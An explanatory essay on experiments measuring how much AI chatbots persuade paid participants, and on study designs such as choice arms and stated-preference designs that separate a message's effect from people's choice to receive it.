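# Forced exposure in AI persuasion experiments and voluntary use of AI in daily life

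## What is forced exposure, and how does it differ from ordinary use of AI?

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a chatbot can change what people think. In most of them, researchers pay the participants, pick the topic and require a conversation. In daily life, people decide whether to ask an AI anything, what to ask, how much of the answer to read and when to stop. The best-known figures on AI's persuasive power come from the paid experiments, but most of the worry is about its effect in daily life.

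*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes a procedure typical of the field. A British adult registered with Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, opens a questionnaire. She writes a few sentences about what she would change in the world, which lets the researchers screen out people who type nonsense, and she answers two attention checks. She then sees one of 60 policies, chosen at random, and rates how much she supports it. A chatbot argues for the policy, and the button to continue appears only after two rounds of messages. Afterwards she rates her support again.

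In ordinary use, someone at home might read a headline about rent controls, ask the chatbot on his phone whether they work, skim the first lines of the reply and close the app. He chose the topic himself, and presumably nobody told the chatbot to persuade him.

*Forced exposure* is an experimental condition in which people receive a persuasive message because a researcher assigned it, not because they chose it. Participants consent and can close the browser at any time, though they usually lose their payment if they do. *Voluntary exposure* is contact with a message that a person chose to start and can end at any time without penalty. *Involuntary exposure* is contact with AI text that a person did not ask for, such as a summary that a search engine places above its results, but with no researcher giving them a reason to stay on the page. *Selective exposure* is the tendency to choose information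 that fits one's existing views or interests. Assigning topics at random prevents it because participants can't choose their topic.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists had terms for this gap long before chatbots. John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes opinion change in two steps. A person must first receive a message and can only then accept or reject it. To receive a message is to "be exposed to and comprehend" it, in the wording that Magazinnik reproduces for MIT students in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*.

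Whether people receive a political message depends mostly on how closely they follow politics, while whether they accept it depends on how well it fits their values. Zaller expected this fit to matter most among well-informed people, who can tell when a message clashes with what they believe. On this account, well-informed people are easy to reach but hard to persuade, and the opposite is true of inattentive people. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, credits older studies with the idea that receiving and accepting a message are separate steps, and still considers the core model sound.

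*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005), whose title is short for "receive, accept, sample", found only partial support for Zaller's account. It tested the first two steps on the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over free trade with the United States. About half of the respondents could say where the parties and their leaders stood on closer ties with the US. The share was 65 percent among the most politically aware third and 30 percent among the least aware third, much as Zaller would predict. The evidence on acceptance was weaker, because values strongly shaped opinion on the trade agreement but did so no more among the politically aware than among everyone else. The distinction between receiving and accepting a message is therefore better supported than Zaller's account of who resists. And since about half of the voters had not taken in the parties' positions on the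 campaign's main issue, an experiment that ensures everyone receives the message leaves out a major obstacle to persuasion.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied the two steps, reception and acceptance, to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They use "forced exposure" to describe the conditions of their own survey experiments, and they criticize the field because almost everyone measures acceptance and takes reception for granted.

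### Five stages

A television advertisement plays whether or not the viewer does anything, but a chatbot conversation requires the user to start typing and keep going. Receiving a chatbot's message can therefore be divided into four stages: being reached, starting the conversation, staying in it and paying attention. Accepting the message is a fifth stage. A paid experiment is designed so that participants are reached and start the conversation. It also requires a minimum length of conversation and encourages attention, leaving only acceptance fully up to the participants.

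Researchers recruit the participants in an experiment before anyone talks to a chatbot, and getting those participants to start the chat is hardly an obstacle. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, two of the three groups saw a card before the chat, and one version of the card stated that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion. Of the 1,025 people who got as far as a card, 15 left before the chat began. A larger share would presumably decline if a stranger's campaign invited them in those words.

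Staying in a conversation can be partly voluntary even when the exposure is forced. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid participants a fixed fee, which was secured after two turns, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. This is evidence that people found the exchange engaging, but they had already sat down to do a survey and had nothing else competing for the next ten minutes.

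Researchers take several steps to help ensure that participants are attentive. Before the main experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr removed 56 people who failed the writing task and 53 who failed both attention checks. Participants then had to type a message in every round of chat. Chen and colleagues, who compared their chatbot with videos of human advocates, made participants watch the videos and told them to do so attentively.

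The remaining step is acceptance, where participants can reject whatever they like, but they usually hear only one side. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) proposed a version of the two-step model in which citizens meet two opposing streams of messages, which is closer to how voters experience an election.

The man with the phone can drop out at any of the five stages, and across many people these losses compound. If half drop out at each of the first four stages, about six in a hundred reach the fifth.

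### What the numbers measure

In the standard procedure, participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that has no conversation, and everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the average final rating in the conversation group minus the average in the control group. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and anything else that might shift an answer (second thoughts, the morning's news, answering twice) should affect both equally.

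The experiments used different control groups. Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had theirs chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject, so that both groups spent time talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no control group of this kind. All 1,500 of their participants talked to the persuasive chatbot, because the experiment tested whether labels reduce its influence. Their figure of 12.6 points for people who saw no label is therefore only a before-and-after change. It is probably high, because they chose policies on which earlier participants had changed their minds easily.

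On the simplest of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's questions, where 0 meant strongly opposing the policy and 100 strongly supporting it, the average answer across all three groups rose from 47 to 59, from just below the midpoint to a little above it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring wine.

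A *scale point* is one step on the 0-to-100 line. A *percentage point* is the difference between two percentages, as when support for a policy rises from 40 percent of people to 50 percent. Papers in this field often write "percentage points", or "pp", for scale points, so a 10 pp effect doesn't necessarily mean that one person in ten changed sides. If everyone moves from 30 to 40, the average rises by ten points but nobody becomes a supporter. The average rises by the same amount if everyone moves from 45 to 55, but then everyone goes from opposing the policy to supporting it.

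Chen and colleagues report one of their experiments both as a change in average agreement and as a change in the share of people in favour. Averaged over three questions about benefits for undocumented immigrants, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point agreement scale, or about 9 percent of the scale's range. On the college tuition question, the share of people in favour rose by roughly 13 percentage points. In the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, "pp" means scale points in the studies of attitudes and pence out of a £1 bonus in a study of charitable giving. The same paper also reports, as a share of people rather than in "pp", that 48 percent of initial opponents ended up supporting the policy after talking to an AI.

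Attitude ratings are also only answers to survey questions. Zaller now thinks his book gave such answers too much importance. He points to work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters readily repeat their leaders' positions on issues but give those positions little weight when choosing a candidate.

### Participants and everyone invited

Suppose a campaign invites 1,000 people to talk to its chatbot. Ten of them do, and each moves by ten points. The average change across all 1,000 people is then 0.1 points.

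The experiments report something like the ten. The *per-participant effect* is the average change, against a control group, among people assigned to the conversation in an experiment where nearly all complete it. The *per-invited effect* is the average change across everyone offered the message, including those who ignored it; statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect. What connects a campaign's per-invited effect to the conversations it manages to hold is *take-up*, the share of people offered a conversation who start one. If the people who ignore the invitation do not change at all, then

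per-invited effect = take-up × average effect on those who take part

which in the example is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Nobody in the example actually moved by 0.1 points. Ten people moved a good deal and 990 did not move.

Multiplying an experiment's per-participant effect by a realistic take-up rate works as a forecast only if the people who would start a conversation of their own accord respond like the average paid participant. The calculation should use the *effect among choosers*, the average change the message causes in people who would choose it if free to do so. This could be smaller than the laboratory figure. If Zaller is right, people who follow politics closely are the most likely to start such a conversation and the least likely to change their minds when the message conflicts with their values, though Dobrzynska and Blais found no such pattern in Canada. The effect could also be larger,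 since someone who takes the trouble to ask may really want an answer. Experiments that let some randomly selected participants pick what they see can measure the effect among choosers directly.

Paid participants also don't represent the whole population. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that their participants had chosen to take part in online surveys, many of them in several sessions, and that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently. Even under forced exposure, which removes the choice of message, participants have still chosen to take part in a survey.

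### Why researchers force exposure

Forced exposure is still a sensible design. Suppose people who have asked a chatbot about rent controls favour them more than people who have not. The chatbot may have persuaded them, or people who already favoured rent controls may have been more likely to ask. Random assignment rules out the second explanation, but only if people go along with their assignment. If most of them leave before seeing the message, comparing only those who stayed brings back the same problem, and comparing everyone dilutes the effect by including people who never saw the message.

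The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so small effects take very large samples to detect. Ratings in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much spread, and the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level, a trial needs about 100 people per group to detect a shift of ten points and about a million per group to detect a shift of 0.1 points.

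For some purposes, the size of the effect outside the laboratory hardly matters. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how persuasive different models and prompts were, and testing them all under the same forced conditions is a fair way to do that. But even comparisons can miss effects that depend on people being free to leave. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions and warned them that it would try to change their opinion, the average shift fell to 6.3 points. They point out that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner, and that their design cannot measure whether such a warning would stop people from engaging at all. The warning may well protect people more than the experiment could show.

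The dispute is about what the laboratory estimate can be used to claim. There is good evidence that a conversation of this kind moves participants by about ten points, at least for the moment. Whether chatbots will move the public by that much depends on all five stages, and the researchers who run these experiments are mostly careful not to claim that they will. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Simon goes further, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard one.

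His point applies most to a campaign that has to attract strangers to its own chatbot. It is weaker for general-purpose assistants, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. These users have largely passed the first two stages before any question of persuasion comes up.

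## What have the paid experiments found, and what did they require of participants?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from a group of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and at several British and American universities. In three of their papers, they test how far a chatbot can change people's opinions, whether it is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, and whether it can get people to act.

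Hackenburg and colleagues published *The Levers of Political Persuasion* in *Science* in December 2025. They recruited 76,977 UK adults and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, a conversation moved people's opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 0-to-100 scale, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the chatbot, its instructions and its training. Those moved people 15.9 points, which gives some idea of what a campaign could gain by tuning all three at once.

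Some participants only read a 200-word message instead of chatting with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model added another 2.9. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. So the message alone produced about two-thirds of the total effect. This matters for ordinary use because someone who would never sit through seven rounds of political argument might still read one short answer. But the readers in the experiment were also paid to take part.

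*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies for everyone, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

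The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, the tournament's top performers by 7.2, the canvassers by 6.9 and the ordinary survey workers by 4.7. The AI models moved people by 13 to 14 points, depending on the analysis. Most of the debaters then returned for another eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

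All of these figures describe opinions minutes after the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants in the contest with experts again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

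### Why the AI models persuade

A model's size mattered less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times the computing power in a model's initial training would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

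For their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points. One model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

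The model's instructions also changed how persuasive it was. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as it could produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views first both work for human campaigners, but they were less effective here than the simple instruction.

The researchers' explanation is *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions they tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation between experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that their developers had post-trained. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because an instruction to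 use facts may change a model's tone and structure as well as its number of claims.

In a tougher test against human experts, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second, so seven replies came to about 2,000 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human speed and message length. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it tied with the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them.

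Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages changes several things at once, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between three explanations for why claims persuade: each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The difference matters outside the laboratory because someone who skims the answer will be persuaded much less if people have to take in each claim, but may be persuaded almost as much if the length of the list is what impresses them.

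When the AI made more claims, it also made more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the AI's claims as accurate overall. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the 500 conversations with the highest expected effect, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

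The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, participants were poor at noticing errors. In the contest with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

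### From opinions to actions

Moving ten points on a rating scale commits a participant to nothing, so *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked people to sign real petitions. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, AI models argued for petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked to sign.

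Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

However, the signing page opened inside the survey right after the conversation, whereas a campaign would have to get people to the petition itself. Some participants may also have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The control group got the same request, which removes much of that problem, but people who had just spent seven minutes hearing why they should sign may have felt the expectation more strongly.

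Surprisingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so they do not mean that the individuals who changed their minds failed to sign. They are also imprecise. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

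The ranking of the strategies is stronger evidence. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. So information density may explain how AI changes opinions but not how it gets people to act.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters. Existing supporters are presumably also the people most willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot. If so, letting people choose whether to talk to it might greatly reduce changes of opinion but have a smaller effect on signatures.

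In the contest with experts, each participant also received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants did with it.

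Participants donated from small bonuses that the researchers had just given them, and the size of the effect depended on what the AI argued for. In the first petition experiment, where the AI mostly argued for something other than donating, donations rose by only 4.9 percent of the bonus.

### What participants had to do

The table sets out the conditions in the 2025 study of opinions, the 2026 contest with experts and the 2026 study of petitions.

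| | Opinions | Contest with experts | Petitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fixed fee | About £12 an hour, plus £1 to keep or donate in the charity experiment | About £12 an hour, plus a bonus of 50p to £4 in the first experiment |
| Topic | One issue at random | One of ten policies that the debaters had picked, or Save the Children | One of eight petitions at random |
| Side the persuader took | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance | Always in favour of signing |
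| Number of turns | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| Typical conversation | 7 turns, 9 minutes (average) | 6 turns, 14 minutes (median); 5 turns, 10 minutes for the charity | 4.9 turns, 7 minutes (average) |
| What participants knew | The study might involve talking to an AI | Nothing about whether their partner was a person or an AI | The AI had instructions to hide its aim; the researchers explained the study afterwards |
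| Left after random assignment | 1.7 to 3.5 percent | 3.5 to 5.0 percent | 4.0 and 2.9 percent |

In the contest with experts, as in the study of opinions, participants could end the chat after their second turn. Most stayed longer, and a typical participant stayed for six turns. Participants had no say in whether they discussed politics, which issue they discussed or which side they heard.

Nothing like those first decisions happens when someone opens ChatGPT with their own question. A text message from a political campaign is closer to the contest with experts, because the recipient may not know the sender's aim or whether a human wrote it.

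Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) required more of participants in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. They asked Italian adults to talk to an AI model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, with each person keeping the same topic throughout. Every session began with at least 50 words from the participant on their own position and ran for ten rounds, for a total of 40 rounds per person.

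### Who joins and who drops out

People select themselves into or out of an experiment both before and after random assignment, and random assignment deals with these two problems very differently. Before assignment, people decide whether to join a survey panel, accept a particular study and make enough effort to pass its screening questions. After assignment, they can leave before giving a final answer, which researchers call *attrition*.

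Suppose that people who join survey panels are unusually open to new arguments. If they are randomly assigned to a chatbot group or a control group, both groups will be similarly open-minded, so the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the chatbot's effect on people like them. It may not be a fair estimate for the general public. If people outside the panel are more stubborn, the effect on them will be smaller, and researchers couldn't tell this from the experiment.

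Almost the whole field has this limitation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Each study recruited its participants through Prolific, MTurk or Lucid, which are online services. On average, the studies found no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. This conflicts with the result of the later contest with experts, but most of the estimates came from single messages rather than conversations, and many of those messages came from versions of GPT-3. More studies of this type would make the average more precise for people who take online surveys, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about everyone else.

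Random assignment does not protect an experiment from bias caused by people who quit afterwards. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people would each give an average rating of 50, and one group uses a chatbot that has no effect on opinion. If 50 people in that group find the chatbot annoying and quit, and all of them would have given a rating of 0, the remaining 950 will average 52.6. The chatbot will appear to have moved opinion by 2.6 points, but the whole difference comes from the people who quit.

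The example also shows that attrition cannot explain the main findings. Even if the control group lost 50 people who would all have answered 100, the false effect would be only about five points. The experiments lost at most 5 percent of their participants and found average effects of 9 to 14 points. In the study of opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues also repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results held.

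Attrition is a bigger worry for smaller differences, such as the AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters. In two of the four experiments in the contest with experts, people who talked to an AI were less likely to leave than people who talked to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated Lee bounds, which trim the group that kept more of its members until both groups have lost the same share. They did this once by removing the highest ratings and once by removing the lowest, and the AI stayed ahead in both cases.

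People also rarely left the control conversation, in which an AI discussed a nonpolitical topic. The uneven attrition may reflect impatience with partners who took a minute and a half to reply. If so, an AI's speed may help it keep people in a conversation as well as persuade them, and this advantage could be larger among people who are free to leave at any time.

Longer studies lose far more people. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 members of an Italian survey panel, chosen to represent the adult population, and 814 completed all four weeks. The rest include people who never started and people who dropped out. After quality checks, the researchers analysed 770 people. Those who trusted AI more also tended to report that the conversations had changed their opinions more. If trust in AI also makes people more likely to complete 40 rounds of conversation, those who finished were easier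 to persuade than the invited group as a whole.

Low attrition makes a comparison more trustworthy, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people would leave an unpaid conversation, since payment is presumably one reason so few participants left the paid ones.

### What the researchers say about unpaid conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues raised the problem themselves in all three papers. In the study of opinions, they called it "a critical bottleneck" and suggested that the conditions under which AI persuades best may be the "most difficult to achieve in the real world", possibly because people lack interest in politics and other things compete for their attention. In the contest with experts, they wrote that conversations with a median length of 14 minutes "are demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context". In the petition study, they acknowledged that payment had given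 them "a degree of captive attention".

The eight strategies in the petition study differed little in the number of signatures they produced, so Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be "obtaining exposure or engagement" rather than finding the right technique. Switching from the worst strategy to the best raised the effect on signing from 16.2 to 23.7 points, an increase of just under half. A campaign could gain more by doubling the number of people who agree to talk, provided that the newcomers respond like the others.

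These are informed judgments rather than measurements, because everyone in the three studies had already accepted a paid task. Measuring how many people would start such a conversation without pay requires an experiment that lets them decline.

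## How can an experiment separate the effect of a message from the choice to receive it?

In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959), the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland asked why messages changed attitudes a great deal in experiments while surveys of real audiences found little change.

Self-selection can make the same message appear persuasive in an experiment and ineffective in a survey. An experimenter shows the message to everyone in the sample, including people who would normally avoid it. Outside the laboratory, political messages tend to reach people who already agree with them, and their views can't shift much further in that direction. A survey could therefore find almost no change in the audience even if the message would have persuaded everyone who avoided it.

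But people can be made to watch a message without being persuaded by it. During the Second World War, researchers ran controlled experiments with the orientation films that the US Army showed its soldiers. According to the Social Science Research Council, the films taught the men many facts but had more limited effects on their opinions and little or no effect on their motivation.

Surveys of real audiences can also exaggerate persuasion, because viewers of a conservative news channel may have been conservative before they started watching. To measure the channel's effect, researchers need to know what those viewers would have thought without it.

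### Adding a choice arm

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed adding a *choice arm* to the usual randomly assigned groups. People are randomly assigned to this arm too, but then pick what they see. The idea was already known in medicine, where a patient's preference for one treatment may affect how well it works.

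Suppose the message is an article in favour of rent controls and the alternative is a recipe. A computer randomly assigns some participants to read the article, some to read the recipe and some to choose between them. "Choosers" are the people who would pick the article if given the choice, and *a* is their share of all participants. Random assignment gives each group about the same share of choosers, although researchers can identify them only in the group that chooses.

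| Group | What choosers read | What everyone else reads |
|---|---|---|
| Forced message | Article | Article |
| Forced control | Recipe | Recipe |
| Choice arm | Article | Recipe |

The choice arm and the forced control differ only in what the choosers read. Any gap between the two averages must therefore come from the choosers, and dividing the gap by their share of the group gives the average effect on each of them:

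effect among choosers = (choice-arm mean − forced-control mean) / *a*

Between the forced message group and the choice arm, only the reading of the other participants differs, so the same reasoning gives

effect among everyone else = (forced-message mean − choice-arm mean) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose average support for rent controls is 60 in the forced message group, 50 in the forced control group and 51 in the choice arm, where 20 percent picked the article. The effect among choosers is (51 − 50) / 0.2 = 5 points. The effect among everyone else is (60 − 51) / 0.8 = 11.25 points. The average of the two effects, weighted by each group's share, is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 11.25 = 10 points, which equals the difference between the two forced groups. A standard experiment would measure only this 10-point average, which is twice the effect on people who would choose to read the article.

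Comparing readers with non-readers inside the choice arm would be worse. Suppose the people who picked the article average 65 afterwards and those who picked the recipe average 47.5, which gives the group average of 51. The article caused only 5 points of that 17.5-point gap. The other 12.5 were there from the start, because people who favour rent controls were more likely to want to read about them.

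This design gives a less precise estimate, because dividing by *a* magnifies the random error along with the effect. With 1,000 people in each group, and answers that vary as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the forced effect has a margin of error of about 2 points. The margin for the effect among choosers is five times as wide, about 11 points, so the researchers couldn't distinguish an effect of 5 points from zero. They would need groups 25 times as large to reduce that margin to 2 points.

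Gaines and Kuklinski had this problem with their own data on political attack ads. CRAN's *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation for a statistical software package, reproduces some of the results. Among Republicans, the estimated effect of forced exposure on ratings of Barack Obama was −5.6 points, with a standard error of 5.1. For Republicans who would have chosen the treatment, the estimate was −9.5, with a standard error of 13.1. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

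### What the formulas assume

Random assignment justifies the assumption that choosers are equally common in every group, but it does not ensure that being free to choose leaves people's responses unchanged. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) calls this second assumption no "design effect". It means that a person who would pick the article reacts to it the same way whether she picked it or a computer assigned it to her.

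People may respond differently to an article they chose than to the same article when it is assigned to them. They may read more carefully if they picked it, or resent it if someone made them read it. Even a small effect of this kind matters, because the formula magnifies it too. If the freedom to choose made everyone in the choice arm half a point more favourable to rent controls, the true effect among choosers in the example would be 2.5 points rather than 5.

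The assumption is harder to defend for a chatbot than for an article. An article contains the same words whoever picked it, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types. Someone with her own question will probably type different things from someone a researcher has asked to discuss rent controls, so the two may not receive the same message.

Attrition is a threat here too, since participants who badly want to avoid the article may quit when they find they must read it. Knox and colleagues leave this problem to future research. The two formulas also work only when there are two options.

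### Partisan news and people who would rather read about groceries

Research on partisan news needs at least three options: an outlet that leans the reader's way, one that leans the other way, and something that isn't political. With three options, the formulas no longer work. Among people forced to read an article from Fox News, the conservative American channel, some would have chosen Fox, some its liberal rival MSNBC, and some an article about food. A choice arm shows how the people who choose Fox respond to it, but it can't separate the responses of the other two groups, because neither reads Fox when free to choose.

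In *Persuading the Enemy* (2019), de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues separated the effect of a message from the choice to receive it by asking everyone beforehand what they would choose. They call this the preference-incorporating choice and assignment (PICA) design.

Researchers recruited 7,298 Americans online and asked whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. Participants then answered unrelated questions and did distracting tasks, to make their stated preference less likely to influence what they did later. Half then received one of the three articles at random, and the other half picked one. The Fox and MSNBC articles were about legalising marijuana and were nearly identical apart from their slant, while the Food Network articles covered subjects such as saving money on groceries. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about marijuana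 and other drugs, which the researchers combined into an index from 0 to 1, where higher numbers meant more opposition to legalisation.

In the half that could choose, 41 percent picked Fox, 30 percent the Food Network and 28 percent MSNBC. Among Republicans, 61 percent picked Fox and 12 percent MSNBC. Among Democrats, 24 percent picked Fox and 45 percent MSNBC.

 

People who had said they preferred Fox and then picked it scored 0.16 higher on the index than people who had done the same with MSNBC. Most of that gap came from differences between the people who picked each article. In the half that had no choice, reading Fox rather than MSNBC raised scores by 0.04 among those who had said they preferred the Food Network, by 0.035 among those who preferred Fox, and by 0.018 among those who preferred MSNBC, a difference that could be due to chance. The 0.16 gap was at least four times as large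 as any of these effects.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that people who would have chosen entertainment were the most persuadable. Among these people, the effect was in the expected direction on all ten questions, and three more experiments on other topics produced largely similar patterns. But the estimates of 0.04 and 0.035 differ by only half a point on a 100-point scale, which is weak evidence for a ranking. A safer conclusion is that people who would have skipped political news moved about as much as people who would have read Fox.

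Participants who picked an article also held much the same opinions afterward as participants who happened to receive the one they had said they preferred. This is some evidence that choosing did not itself change how people responded, at least for short articles.

### When people say one thing and pick another

These estimates sort people by what they said they would choose. In the half that could choose, 81 to 84 percent of each group picked what they had named earlier, so nearly one in five switched within a single survey. Random switching would mainly blur the differences between groups, but switching can bias the estimates if switchers respond differently from everyone else.

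Knox and colleagues found signs that people who choose the same kind of programme respond differently depending on what they earlier said they wanted. In a 2014 experiment, 3,023 American adults watched clips from political or entertainment programmes. Among those who freely picked a political programme from their own side, people who had earlier asked for entertainment gave a rating of 0.60 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.67 from people who had asked for the political programme.

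Since nobody can identify the switchers among people who had no choice, Knox and colleagues calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data. Suppose that people who said they preferred the recipe have to read the article on rent controls, and that their support afterwards averages 58. Judging by the choice arm, 90 percent of them would have picked the recipe and 10 percent would have switched to the article. If the switchers' answers could be anything from 0 to 100, the average among the other 90 percent lies between 53.3 and 64.4. If those people average 50 after reading the recipe, the article raised their support by between 3.3 and 14.4 points. A larger sample would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing who would have switched.

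The full method repeats this for each combination of stated and actual choice and uses the whole spread of answers, not just the averages. When de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues applied it, none of their effects on opinion remained statistically significant.

People who say they prefer Fox presumably have something in common with people who pick it, so assuming nothing about switchers is probably too cautious. Knox and colleagues therefore let researchers set a limit, ρ, on how far the average response of people who name an option may differ from that of people who actually choose it. Setting ρ to zero assumes that stated preferences are as good as real choices. Researchers then raise ρ until the range of possible effects includes zero.

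For the 0.04 effect among people who preferred entertainment, that happened when ρ reached 0.02, or 0.01 after allowing for sampling error. A mismatch of one or two points on a 100-point scale would put the finding in doubt. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues say their results can hold under reasonable violations of the assumption but not under large ones.

Choices in a survey may also differ from choices at home. In 2018, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues ran a similar experiment with articles on education policy, reported in *Media Measurement Matters*. For 3,354 participants, they had records of the news sites each person had visited in the previous month. Only 64 percent of the people with the most conservative news diets said they preferred Fox.

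Sorting people by their browsing confirmed one of the earlier findings and undermined another. Among the third of participants whose browsing included the smallest share of news, both Fox and MSNBC moved opinions towards their own side. This fits the idea that people who pay little attention to politics are persuadable once a message reaches them. For partisans, stated preferences suggested that the opposing outlet could change their minds, but browsing records suggested that their opinions changed little and that any change came mostly from outlets on their own side.

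### What else is on the menu

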